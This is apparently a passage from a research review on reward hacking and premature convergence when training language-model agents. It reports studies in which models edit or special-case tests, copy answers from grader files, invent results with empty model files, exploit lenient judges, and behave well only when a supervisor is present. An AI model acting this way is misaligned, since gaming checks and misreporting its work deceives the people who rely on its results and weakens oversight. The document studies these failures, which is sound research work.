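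The second measure also had errors. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, using written rules approved by a human adjudicator. About 48 per cent (uncertainty range 36 to 61 per cent) were actually wrong. In the other cases the extra tests had, for instance, rejected correct code or used inputs that the problem did not allow. The estimate fell from an initial 69 per cent as the adjudicator recognised more of these exceptions. Around 15 per cent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, so the true hacked share was probably near 7 per cent.

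There was no sign that this share grew during training. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. By sampling 16 solutions per problem before training, Zhang could predict quite well on which problems wrong programs would later be rewarded (rank correlation 0.80). On the problem that contributed most of these programs, the 55 that the audit found wrong all differed from one another. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded errors the models already made and did not teach the models to exploit gaps in the tests.

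This is compatible with the growth condition for the hacked share, under which training pushes the model only weakly towards errors while errors are rare. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth, although the data for one were too sparse to exclude a rise of several points. The result may not hold for larger models or longer programs, which Zhang did not test.

### Cheating learned from examples

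The model in Zhang's experiment could not edit the tests, but coding agents often can, because they work in a folder that contains both the program and its tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation with an arithmetic game in which the player must combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3 and 5, the player can reach 16 with (3 + 5) × 2.

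The model receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and another with the test, and it may rewrite both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or edit the test so that it always passes. Most of the reward depends on whether the test passes, and a small part depends on correct formatting. Khalifa and colleagues separately checked each answer against the original numbers and target, which gave them an exact measure of the true objective.

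They first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, although they could have used the same loophole.

Developers commonly fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before starting reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2 per cent) were wrong solutions that the test had accepted, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer.

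After this fine-tuning, the models still cheated on almost none of the puzzles, but cheating rose quickly during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, did so in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at the peak of training and in over 96 per cent in the final evaluation. As cheating spread, some models also stopped solving puzzles they had been able to solve, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense.

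When Khalifa and colleagues removed the few cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, so the examples had caused the earlier cheating in this model. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even when trained with them, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

The examples from o4-mini also influenced how a model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered cheating during reinforcement learning, always changed the puzzle, usually by altering the target.

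*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports another experiment with Countdown-Code in which 10 per cent of the example solutions cheated. A model trained only on the test result again quickly learned to exploit the loophole.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the behaviour carried over to other tasks by giving three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with up to three of the tests visible. A monitoring model then flagged programs that stored the expected outputs instead of computing them, like the Fibonacci table. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged rose from 3 per cent before fine-tuning to 38 per cent after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3 per cent after fine-tuning and 17 per cent after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning accounted for most of the increase.

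The models had never practised this form of cheating in the number game, which suggests that they had learned something more general than how to edit a test file. This evidence is less exact than the arithmetic check, because the monitor's verdicts showed only moderate to substantial agreement with those of human annotators.

### Lenient judges and incomplete rubrics

Many tasks have neither an exact answer nor a test suite. For a medical question, a developer can instead write a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria such as naming a drug's main side effects. A language model then judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met.

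Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways a rubric-based reward can fail. In *verifier failure*, the judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet. In poor rubric design, the response meets the criteria but is still a bad answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same responses using the same rubrics, but had no influence on training. Because only the judge differed, a gap between the training judge's score and the panel's pointed to verifier failure.

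Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

Training made the weak judge's mistakes more frequent, but they were still of much the same kind. For instance, the judge often credited a criterion that required two facts when the response gave only one, or accepted a response that was on the right topic but lacked the specific claim.

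The model trained with the weak judge eventually got worse at medical tasks too. Its score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. This decline did not show in the weak judge's own scores. The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training.

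Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable the same responses were without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, close to the point where the panel's scores peaked. The method also draws on the model's understanding of the rubric's text, so it is consistent with the proof that verdicts alone cannot reveal errors.

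A stronger judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric. The panel compared the medical model's responses from before and after training with the stronger judge. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

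The weighting of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded responses for containing something, and under 9 per cent rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the responses grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76 per cent of its weight on things a response should contain. This may be why the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench even though its answers were worse overall.

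The same three models produced both verdicts, so the reversal probably came from the rubric rather than from differences between judges. But no human readers confirmed which verdict was right, and each combination of subject and judge had only one training run.

### Effects outside the training task

The cheating in Countdown-Code spread from one kind of programming task to another. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported wider effects. Models that learned to hack Anthropic's coding tasks went on to behave badly in unrelated evaluations, according to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Khalifa and colleagues list cooperation with malicious users and sabotage of safety-related code among the results. Researchers call this *emergent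 misalignment* because the training did not directly reward the harmful behaviour.

The Anthropic researchers told the models about the hacks instead of waiting for the models to find them unaided. In one version of the experiment they described the hacks in the prompt, and in another they first taught the models about the hacks through synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

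Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated both versions with open models because they had no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems with three deliberate loopholes. For comparison, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most settings. When the models had only read the documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but both GPT-OSS models did not.

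Golechha and colleagues conclude that training produced hacking consistently but misalignment only inconsistently. In the document version, the highest rate of misaligned behaviour, averaged over six evaluations, was 12.8 per cent, in one run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Most of that came from one evaluation, Frame Colleague, in which this model misbehaved 65 per cent of the time. The comparison model had also drifted towards misalignment, which made the effect of hacking less certain. The larger Olmo model had lower rates but a clearer increase over its comparison model.

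They also found that the documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such effect. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore lead researchers to attribute misalignment to reward hacking when the documents had caused it.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the original claim more strongly. In a simpler open environment, with four or five runs per setting, reward hacking increased misalignment whether the prompt described the hacks or the models had learned about them from documents. Training in an environment without the loopholes reduced misalignment. The effect therefore isn't unique to Anthropic's models, but its size seems to depend heavily on the model and the training method.

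### Planted and natural flaws

Researchers can plant a flaw in a verifier to change one of its properties while keeping everything else the same. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of long decimal numbers, for which a program can compute the exact answer. They used verifiers that made different kinds of mistakes.

Moderate random errors in the checker mostly just slowed learning. So did always rejecting correct answers in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. One checker accepted answers that were nearly right. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every answer, and the models then stopped improving.

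Two other checkers accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off, ending at 64.3 per cent, when the word was "Certainly", and collapsed to 0.6 per cent by the end when it was "python". Final accuracy with a correct checker was 85.6 per cent.

The two words had such different effects because of how the models worked them into their solutions. "Certainly" fits easily before a genuine calculation, but to use "python", the models began to write program code that they could not run and then made up its output. The harm therefore depended on the behaviour that came with the trigger, and even a very low initial rate of wrongful acceptances could end in collapse.

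Experiments with planted words cannot measure how often real verifiers contain a comparable trigger, but existing judges do sometimes have one. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept generic opening phrases. After training against it, 94 per cent of the responses consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, so a single run can easily give the wrong impression of how dangerous a verifier is. This is a reason for caution about the experiments by Helff and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues.

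The table compares the flaws by origin and by whether a single habit can exploit them across many tasks.

| Experiment | Origin of the flaw | Habit that earns reward on many tasks | True performance during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helff and colleagues | A common way to check logical rules | Listing the labels | Levelled off |
| Zhang | An existing test suite | None found | Rose about as much as with better tests |
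| Khalifa and colleagues | Built to resemble real coding environments | Editing the puzzle or the test | Fell in some models |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, weak judge | An existing language model | Covering a topic without meeting the full criterion | Rose, then fell |
| Egashira and colleagues, "python" | Planted | Writing code and inventing its output | Collapsed |

In every experiment except Zhang's, one habit earned reward on many tasks. This difference may explain why the weak Python tests did so little harm. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is useless for the next, so updates from different problems don't reinforce a common strategy, as they would for a habit such as editing the test. The experiments also differ in model size, subject and length of training, so the comparison suggests this explanation but does not establish it. A direct test would put two flaws with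 the same error rate in one environment, one that a single habit can exploit and one that needs a different wrong answer for each task.

The experiments on emergent misalignment are even harder to apply to natural flaws. They used loopholes that were recognisable as cheating, and the researchers had told the models about them in advance. Zhang's wrong programs, however, looked like honest attempts. If misalignment spreads because a model learns that it is cheating, rewarding ordinary bugs may not have that effect. Neither replication tested this.

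## Experiments in which agents settle on narrow strategies

Premature convergence can begin with an agent's first success at a task.

### How early success ends the search

When a task can only pass or fail, GRPO gives the most weight to rare successes. As *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows, if $n^+$ rollouts in a group succeed and $n^-$ fail, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$. By the same calculation, each failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$. For a group of eight, this gives:

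| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training therefore strongly reinforces the first success on a task, whatever route the agent took. The agent then takes that route more often and others less often, so its next success will probably come by the same route. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this feedback loop in a search agent. The agent's *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps.

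Small losses of variety add up over a long task. An agent that takes its usual action with probability 0.99 at each of 50 steps will depart from it at least once in about 39 per cent of rollouts. If the probability rises to 0.999, that share falls to about 5 per cent.

Once all eight rollouts in a group succeed, every advantage is zero. The agent may then fail to learn a better route because it rarely or never tries it. If it takes that route in one rollout out of a hundred, only about 8 per cent of groups will contain it. The agent may also try the better route and receive the same reward as before, which leaves the advantages at zero. More exploration helps only when the better route would earn more, because otherwise the reward doesn't measure what makes that route better.

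Groups without a useful signal are common. *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that about 40 per cent of rollouts had zero advantage in the agent training it measured. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a benefit, because training automatically concentrates on tasks that the model can solve only some of the time. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several workarounds, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO that samples new groups to replace the uniform ones, and GRESO, which saves computation by predicting which tasks will be uninformative and skipping them. Neither method helps the agent choose between two routes that both always succeed.

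*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses what happens if a developer adds artificial failures to a group of successes. With eight of each, every real rollout gets an advantage of about +0.97. This restores the training signal but applies it equally to all the routes the agent took, so it mostly reinforces what the agent already does. A developer who wants the agent to prefer one successful route has to give that route a higher reward.

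### Gridworlds with a hidden score

To tell whether an agent has stopped exploring or has a faulty reward, researchers need to know both the best possible reward and the true objective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) provides small environments in which both are known. The agent moves one cell at a time around a grid and receives an *observed reward*, which is the proxy. A *hidden reward*, which the agent never receives, measures the true objective.

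In Boat Race, the track has eight cells around a central wall, and every second cell has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow cell in the right direction, and each move costs 1. The designers want the agent to complete laps, so the hidden reward counts clockwise moves minus anticlockwise ones. A lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. The agent can also step onto one arrow and back again, which earns 3 − 2 = 1 point for two moves. Both strategies earn half a point per move, or 25 points over 50 moves, but stepping back and forth makes no progress around the track.

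In Absent Supervisor, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The short route crosses a cell where the agent loses another 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present, as in half of all episodes. The agent can see from the grid whether the supervisor is there. The hidden reward always subtracts the 30 points for crossing that cell, because the designers want the agent to take the long route even when the supervisor is absent.

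*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these environments into text and first tested four models without further training. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points of observed reward but only 13.39 of hidden reward. Each unsupervised crossing adds 30 points to the gap between the two rewards, so an average gap of 14.70 means that the model made such a crossing in about 49 per cent of episodes, or nearly every time the supervisor was absent.

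In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth between two cells after step 36. The oscillation appeared in its written reasoning, but it continued. GPT-5-mini's average hidden reward was 12.66, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 48.42 out of a maximum of about 50.

Çağatan and Zhao describe these results as specification gaming, meaning that the models exploited a badly specified reward. This is doubtful because the prompts included neither the goal nor the rewards. A model that crosses a cell without knowing about the penalty may just be taking the shortest path. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They note that the Thinking model scored far higher without instructions, but the 31-point gain suggests that not knowing the goal was a large part of the problem.

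A good hidden score can be misleading too. In another environment, the agent's path crosses a cell that shuts it down half the time unless it presses a button. The designers want it to leave the button alone. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did so and earned a hidden reward of 41.27, the highest of the four models, but its reasoning shows that it had mistaken the shutdown cell for an object to collect. When the cell shut it down, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up."

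### Training on the observed reward

The training experiments are better evidence because the observed reward shaped the models' behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives approximate results for the two largest models in the environments where the observed and hidden rewards differ.

| Environment and model | Observed reward, before and after | Hidden reward, before and after |
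|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | −50, +25 | −56, +10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −62.5, +40 | −62.5, +25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24, +22 | −23, 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35, +22 | −29, 0 |

Learning stalled in the third 7B run on Absent Supervisor. Because of their cost, the 14B runs in the table ended before the models had fully converged. The two smaller models also ended with observed reward far above hidden reward in Absent Supervisor, and settled into the two-cell loop in Boat Race.

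Hidden performance rose in all four rows of Çağatan and Zhao's results, although they write that training fails to improve it and can make it worse. It rose less than the observed reward, so the experiment shows a gap between the two rewards but not over-optimisation.

They attribute the gap to a failure of exploration, arguing that a language model is competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once and then never tries the safe one. This does not explain Boat Race. The trained models earned 22 of a possible 25 points, and laps would have earned no more than a well-executed loop, so GRPO would not have reinforced a perfect lap over such a loop even if a model had tried one. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) also reports that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent discovers the loop when trained on this reward, so competence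 with language isn't necessary to find it. Boat Race therefore shows a faulty reward, but no clear sign of premature convergence.

Absent Supervisor shows both problems. An agent that crossed the penalised cell in every episode would lose an average of 15 points to the supervisor, so its observed reward could not exceed 35. The 7B model's scores are consistent with this strategy. The long route would have earned about 40, so the model had converged too soon on a policy with a lower reward.

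The 14B model reached an observed reward of about 40, which suggests that it usually took the long route when the supervisor was present. Its hidden reward was 15 points lower, as one would expect if it took the short route whenever the supervisor was absent. It had apparently learned to behave well only under supervision. Çağatan and Zhao do not draw this conclusion, and it rests on approximate scores from an unfinished run. If it is right, better learning raised the hidden reward from 10 to 25 but also produced the behaviour that the environment was designed to detect.

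The clearest case of premature convergence comes from Island Navigation, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same. The agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, and either outcome ends the episode. The three smaller models learned to walk into the water, because a short failed episode lost fewer points than a long one. Reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points, and one of the three 14B runs learned to reach it. In a fourth environment, Distributional Shift, training worked well at every model size.

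### Why the remedies failed

Çağatan and Zhao tried several ways to make the models explore more or learn more precisely from their attempts:

- GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, compares actions taken from the same position as well as whole rollouts. It led to the same strategies in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation.
- A prompt that encouraged the model to visit unexplored areas delayed the unsafe strategy in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
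- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference there.
- An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied, had no useful effect at a weight of 0.01. At 0.1, the model's output became incoherent.

The best evidence that premature convergence is hard to fix comes from Island Navigation, where GiGPO and the entropy bonus failed even though the reward was sound. It was the only environment with a sound reward. In Boat Race, exploration alone could not have helped, because the reward doesn't favour laps. In Absent Supervisor, exploration might have led the smaller models to avoid the supervisor's penalty, but they would still have had a reason to cross when unsupervised.

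Even that evidence is limited, because every run used groups of only four rollouts. If the agent reaches the goal once in a hundred attempts, about 4 per cent of these groups will contain a success. Training with larger groups might have worked better.

### Repetition in multi-turn agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had earlier found, in *RAGEN*, that agents narrowed their behaviour in several tasks with ordinary success rewards. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to choose between two gambles, solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, cross a slippery frozen lake, and complete tasks in WebShop. They used both GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

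In the gambling and Sokoban tasks, performance improved at first and then collapsed. Early in training, the models reasoned about the gambles in varied ways, but later they repeated nearly the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this an *Echo Trap*, because training on a model's own successful outputs amplifies whichever pattern succeeded early.

The spread of rewards within a group often narrowed before performance fell. On the frozen lake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. A narrow spread is not always a bad sign, because rewards also become more alike when an agent solves nearly every task. This agent was close to its best performance at step 40. Sudden large updates to the weights accompanied the collapse, so unstable training was part of the problem.

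Wang and colleagues then trained only on the tasks whose rewards varied most between rollouts. Keeping the top 75 per cent of tasks delayed the collapse on the frozen lake from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top half prevented it during the experiment. This is consistent with the zero-advantage mechanism, because the filter removes tasks on which all rollouts earn nearly the same reward.

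RAGEN mainly shows premature convergence followed by unstable training. It does not show over-optimisation, because the measured reward fell. Models sometimes received high rewards for successful actions after incoherent reasoning, which suggests that the reward did not fully account for the quality of reasoning. In Sokoban, the average reasoning shrank from 307 to 90 tokens over 200 steps. Training on WebShop did not collapse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's good initial performance and knowledge of language.

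A follow-up study, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), found that a model can become repetitive without losing entropy. It describes *template collapse*, in which a model's reasoning varies between attempts at the same task but no longer depends on the task. For instance, a shopping agent might phrase its plan in eight different ways, all of which would suit a request for shoes as well as one for a lamp.

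If $X$ is the task and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning is

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The last term is the variety of reasoning within a task, which entropy measures. The *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$ is how much can be inferred about the task from the reasoning, and it can fall to zero while the last term remains high. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues took a passage of reasoning and used the model's probabilities to guess which task in the batch it was written for. If the reasoning has become a template, these guesses are no better than chance.

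In the experiments, this measure declined before the success rate did. Across runs with different settings, one version of the measure had a modest correlation with success (+0.39), while the correlations for measures of entropy had the wrong sign (between −0.11 and −0.14).

RAGEN-2 also adds a step to the mechanism. When all rollouts earn similar rewards, the task's contribution to the update nearly vanishes, but the entropy bonus and the penalty for leaving the reference policy remain at full strength. Because these two terms act in the same way on every task, they can gradually erase the differences in how the model treats different tasks.

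To test this, Wang and colleagues trained separate models on four sets of tasks grouped by how much their rewards varied. Success and mutual information both declined steadily as reward variation decreased. Removing the low-variation tasks raised the best Sokoban success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO from 12.9 to 28.9 per cent. GRPO's result on the frozen lake, however, fell by 3 points. This is good evidence that weak reward signals cause narrowing, but it doesn't show over-optimisation, because the researchers did not compare the reward with a separate true objective.

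*EvoTrainer* (2026) found an Echo Trap in a 4-billion-parameter software agent even as its validation score rose from 29.71 to 33.28 per cent. The average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76, and the number of degenerate attempts rose from 23 to 194. These included long attempts that earned no reward for correctness, so they were not wrong solutions that the checker had accepted. The case shows that a rising score can hide worsening behaviour, but it is not clear evidence of either premature convergence or over-optimisation.

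### Does RLVR reduce the range of solutions?

A model may improve on average and still lose the ability to solve some problems. Researchers look for this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose that before training, a model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 10 per cent, but its pass@50 is over 99 per cent. If training leaves it always solving one problem and never the other, both figures become 50 per cent, so the model does better with one attempt but worse with 50.

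*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the original model overtakes the trained one on pass@$k$, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts, as $k$ increases. If the solutions the trained model lost were correct, this is a form of premature convergence. But pass@$k$ can overstate the original model's ability, because in many attempts the model may reach some correct answers by luck.

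Ye and colleagues' own experiment is less direct. While training a model on an arithmetic game, they repeatedly discarded all but the strongest component of the change in its weights. Ordinary GRPO earned much more reward on the training problems than this restricted version, but did only slightly better on new ones. Ye and colleagues take this as support for the claim that RLVR narrows a model's solutions. The result is more direct evidence of overfitting, because little of the extra reward carried over to new problems, and they did not count how many different solutions the models could find. The experiment does not demonstrate premature convergence or over-optimisation.

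Falling entropy by itself is also weak evidence that agents have settled on a narrow strategy. *R^3* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Cui and colleagues that entropy collapses early in the training of language models and that performance then stops improving. *ECHO* (2026) reports a contrary case, in which agents that asked questions to rule out candidate answers became more decisive without becoming repetitive. With a method that assigns credit to each question, entropy ended at 0.171, compared with 0.663 under ordinary GRPO. But the agents' questions remained almost as varied as they could be, and they resolved 66.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 17.1 per cent under GRPO.

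*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on long tasks, counts a fall in entropy as a collapse only if it persists and the reward has stopped rising. After a collapse, training resumes from an earlier checkpoint with a stronger entropy bonus and smaller updates. Using the stronger bonus from the start could interfere with learning, because the agent already explores a lot early in training and still needs to consolidate its first successes.

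## What has been observed in frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones available, do not publish their training rewards or learning curves. Outsiders therefore can't watch a proxy reward rise while true performance falls, as researchers did with small open models. They can only give a finished model tasks where it could pass the checks without doing the work, and count how often it does so.

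### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes problems from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short algorithmic problems) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects), and alters the tests so that no correct program can pass. In the *one-off* version, a single test requires a wrong value. For example, if a function should return 4 for the input 2, the test may require 5. In the *conflicting* version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The agent is told to follow the written description and leave the tests alone, so every pass is an error that the tests accept, and an agent that follows the instructions scores zero.

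GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected value, or code that counted its own calls so that it could return a different result for the same input the second time.

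The models' cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt told them to stop and report faulty tests, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks fell from 92 to 1 per cent, and o3's fell from over 85 to 33 per cent. The loosest prompt had asked the models to pass all the tests, so some of the cheating may reflect uncertainty about which instruction took priority. Letting agents hand a faulty task to a human cut GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 per cent, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

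Newer models still cheat on these tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) found cheating rates between 78 and 100 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested a later Claude generation on the LiveCodeBench version. Sonnet 5.5 passed 43 per cent of the one-off tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5.6 per cent and Haiku 5.5 passed 3.3 per cent. None passed a conflicting task. Because prompts and tools change these rates so much, the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may come partly from the set-up.

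### Shortcuts beside an honest solution

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests whether agents take shortcuts even when an honest solution exists. The tasks involve building a data pipeline, searching logs, speeding up a program, or reconstructing records from several files. The agent works in a folder that also contains material it could misuse, a setup Thaman describes as common in agent evaluations.

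An o3 agent was asked to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, but instead copied the answers from a file belonging to the grader. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was asked to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never loaded the model, and submitted invented figures with an empty model file.

A grader that the agent cannot access recomputes the correct results, and separate rules search the agent's logs for exploits. The identifiers that o3 copied were correct, so that run counted as both a success and an exploit. The exploit rate therefore measures how often an agent used an illegitimate method, whether or not the result was correct, which makes it different from the hacked share discussed earlier.

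| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, harder versions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o1 | 6.8 | 12.4 |
| o3-mini | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.4 | 15.2 |
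| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

Differences among models with exploit rates near zero mean little, because Thaman scored only about 275 steps and chains of steps per model, so a single exploit changes a rate by almost 0.4 percentage points. The increase on harder tasks is more convincing because it occurred in all 13 models. The harder versions offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete without them, with successful exploit-free runs using a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploits also became much more common at the fifth step of a chain of tasks, the first step whose result the agent could not check for itself. Thaman concludes that agents turn to shortcuts when the legitimate route becomes long or uncertain. Simple repairs, such as moving the grader's files out of the folder, reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without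 a significant loss of correct results.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in more recent models. Its agents build a model that predicts values in a table, and they see the model's score on a public test set. In one task, the same people or devices appear in both the training data and the public test set, so the agent can look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. This fails on a held-out set with new people or devices. The agent never sees the held-out score, which is used to measure the true objective.

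Language model judges classified 57.1 per cent of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 50.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments. Across all models, it was 60.2 per cent in the half of runs with no instruction about valid methods, where an agent told only to raise a public score might reasonably use every column it receives. It was still 54.0 per cent in the half with a rule against such shortcuts.

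Roth and colleagues found that instructions had a clearer effect. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder with a notice that agents should not explore it, and recorded every access. Without further instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5 per cent of tasks. A general request to avoid unintended solutions cut this to 15.9 per cent, and a request not to open solutions or tests cut it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 16.3 per cent of tasks even when the prompt named the folder and forbade reading it.

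A model's rate of reward hacking varies from one test to another. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 or Kimi K3, but cheated least of the four on ImpossibleBench. On EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks, all four cheated at most 2 per cent of the time. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found reward hacking in most runs on one benchmark but in no runs on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

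### How cheating spoiled a measurement

Evaluators face the same problem as a training algorithm when they count every accepted run as a success. METR (2026), which tests AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it measured the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating runs.

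| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Each rule rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting the runs as failures is wrong if the model could have done some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them is harmless only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty, and here it left no data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

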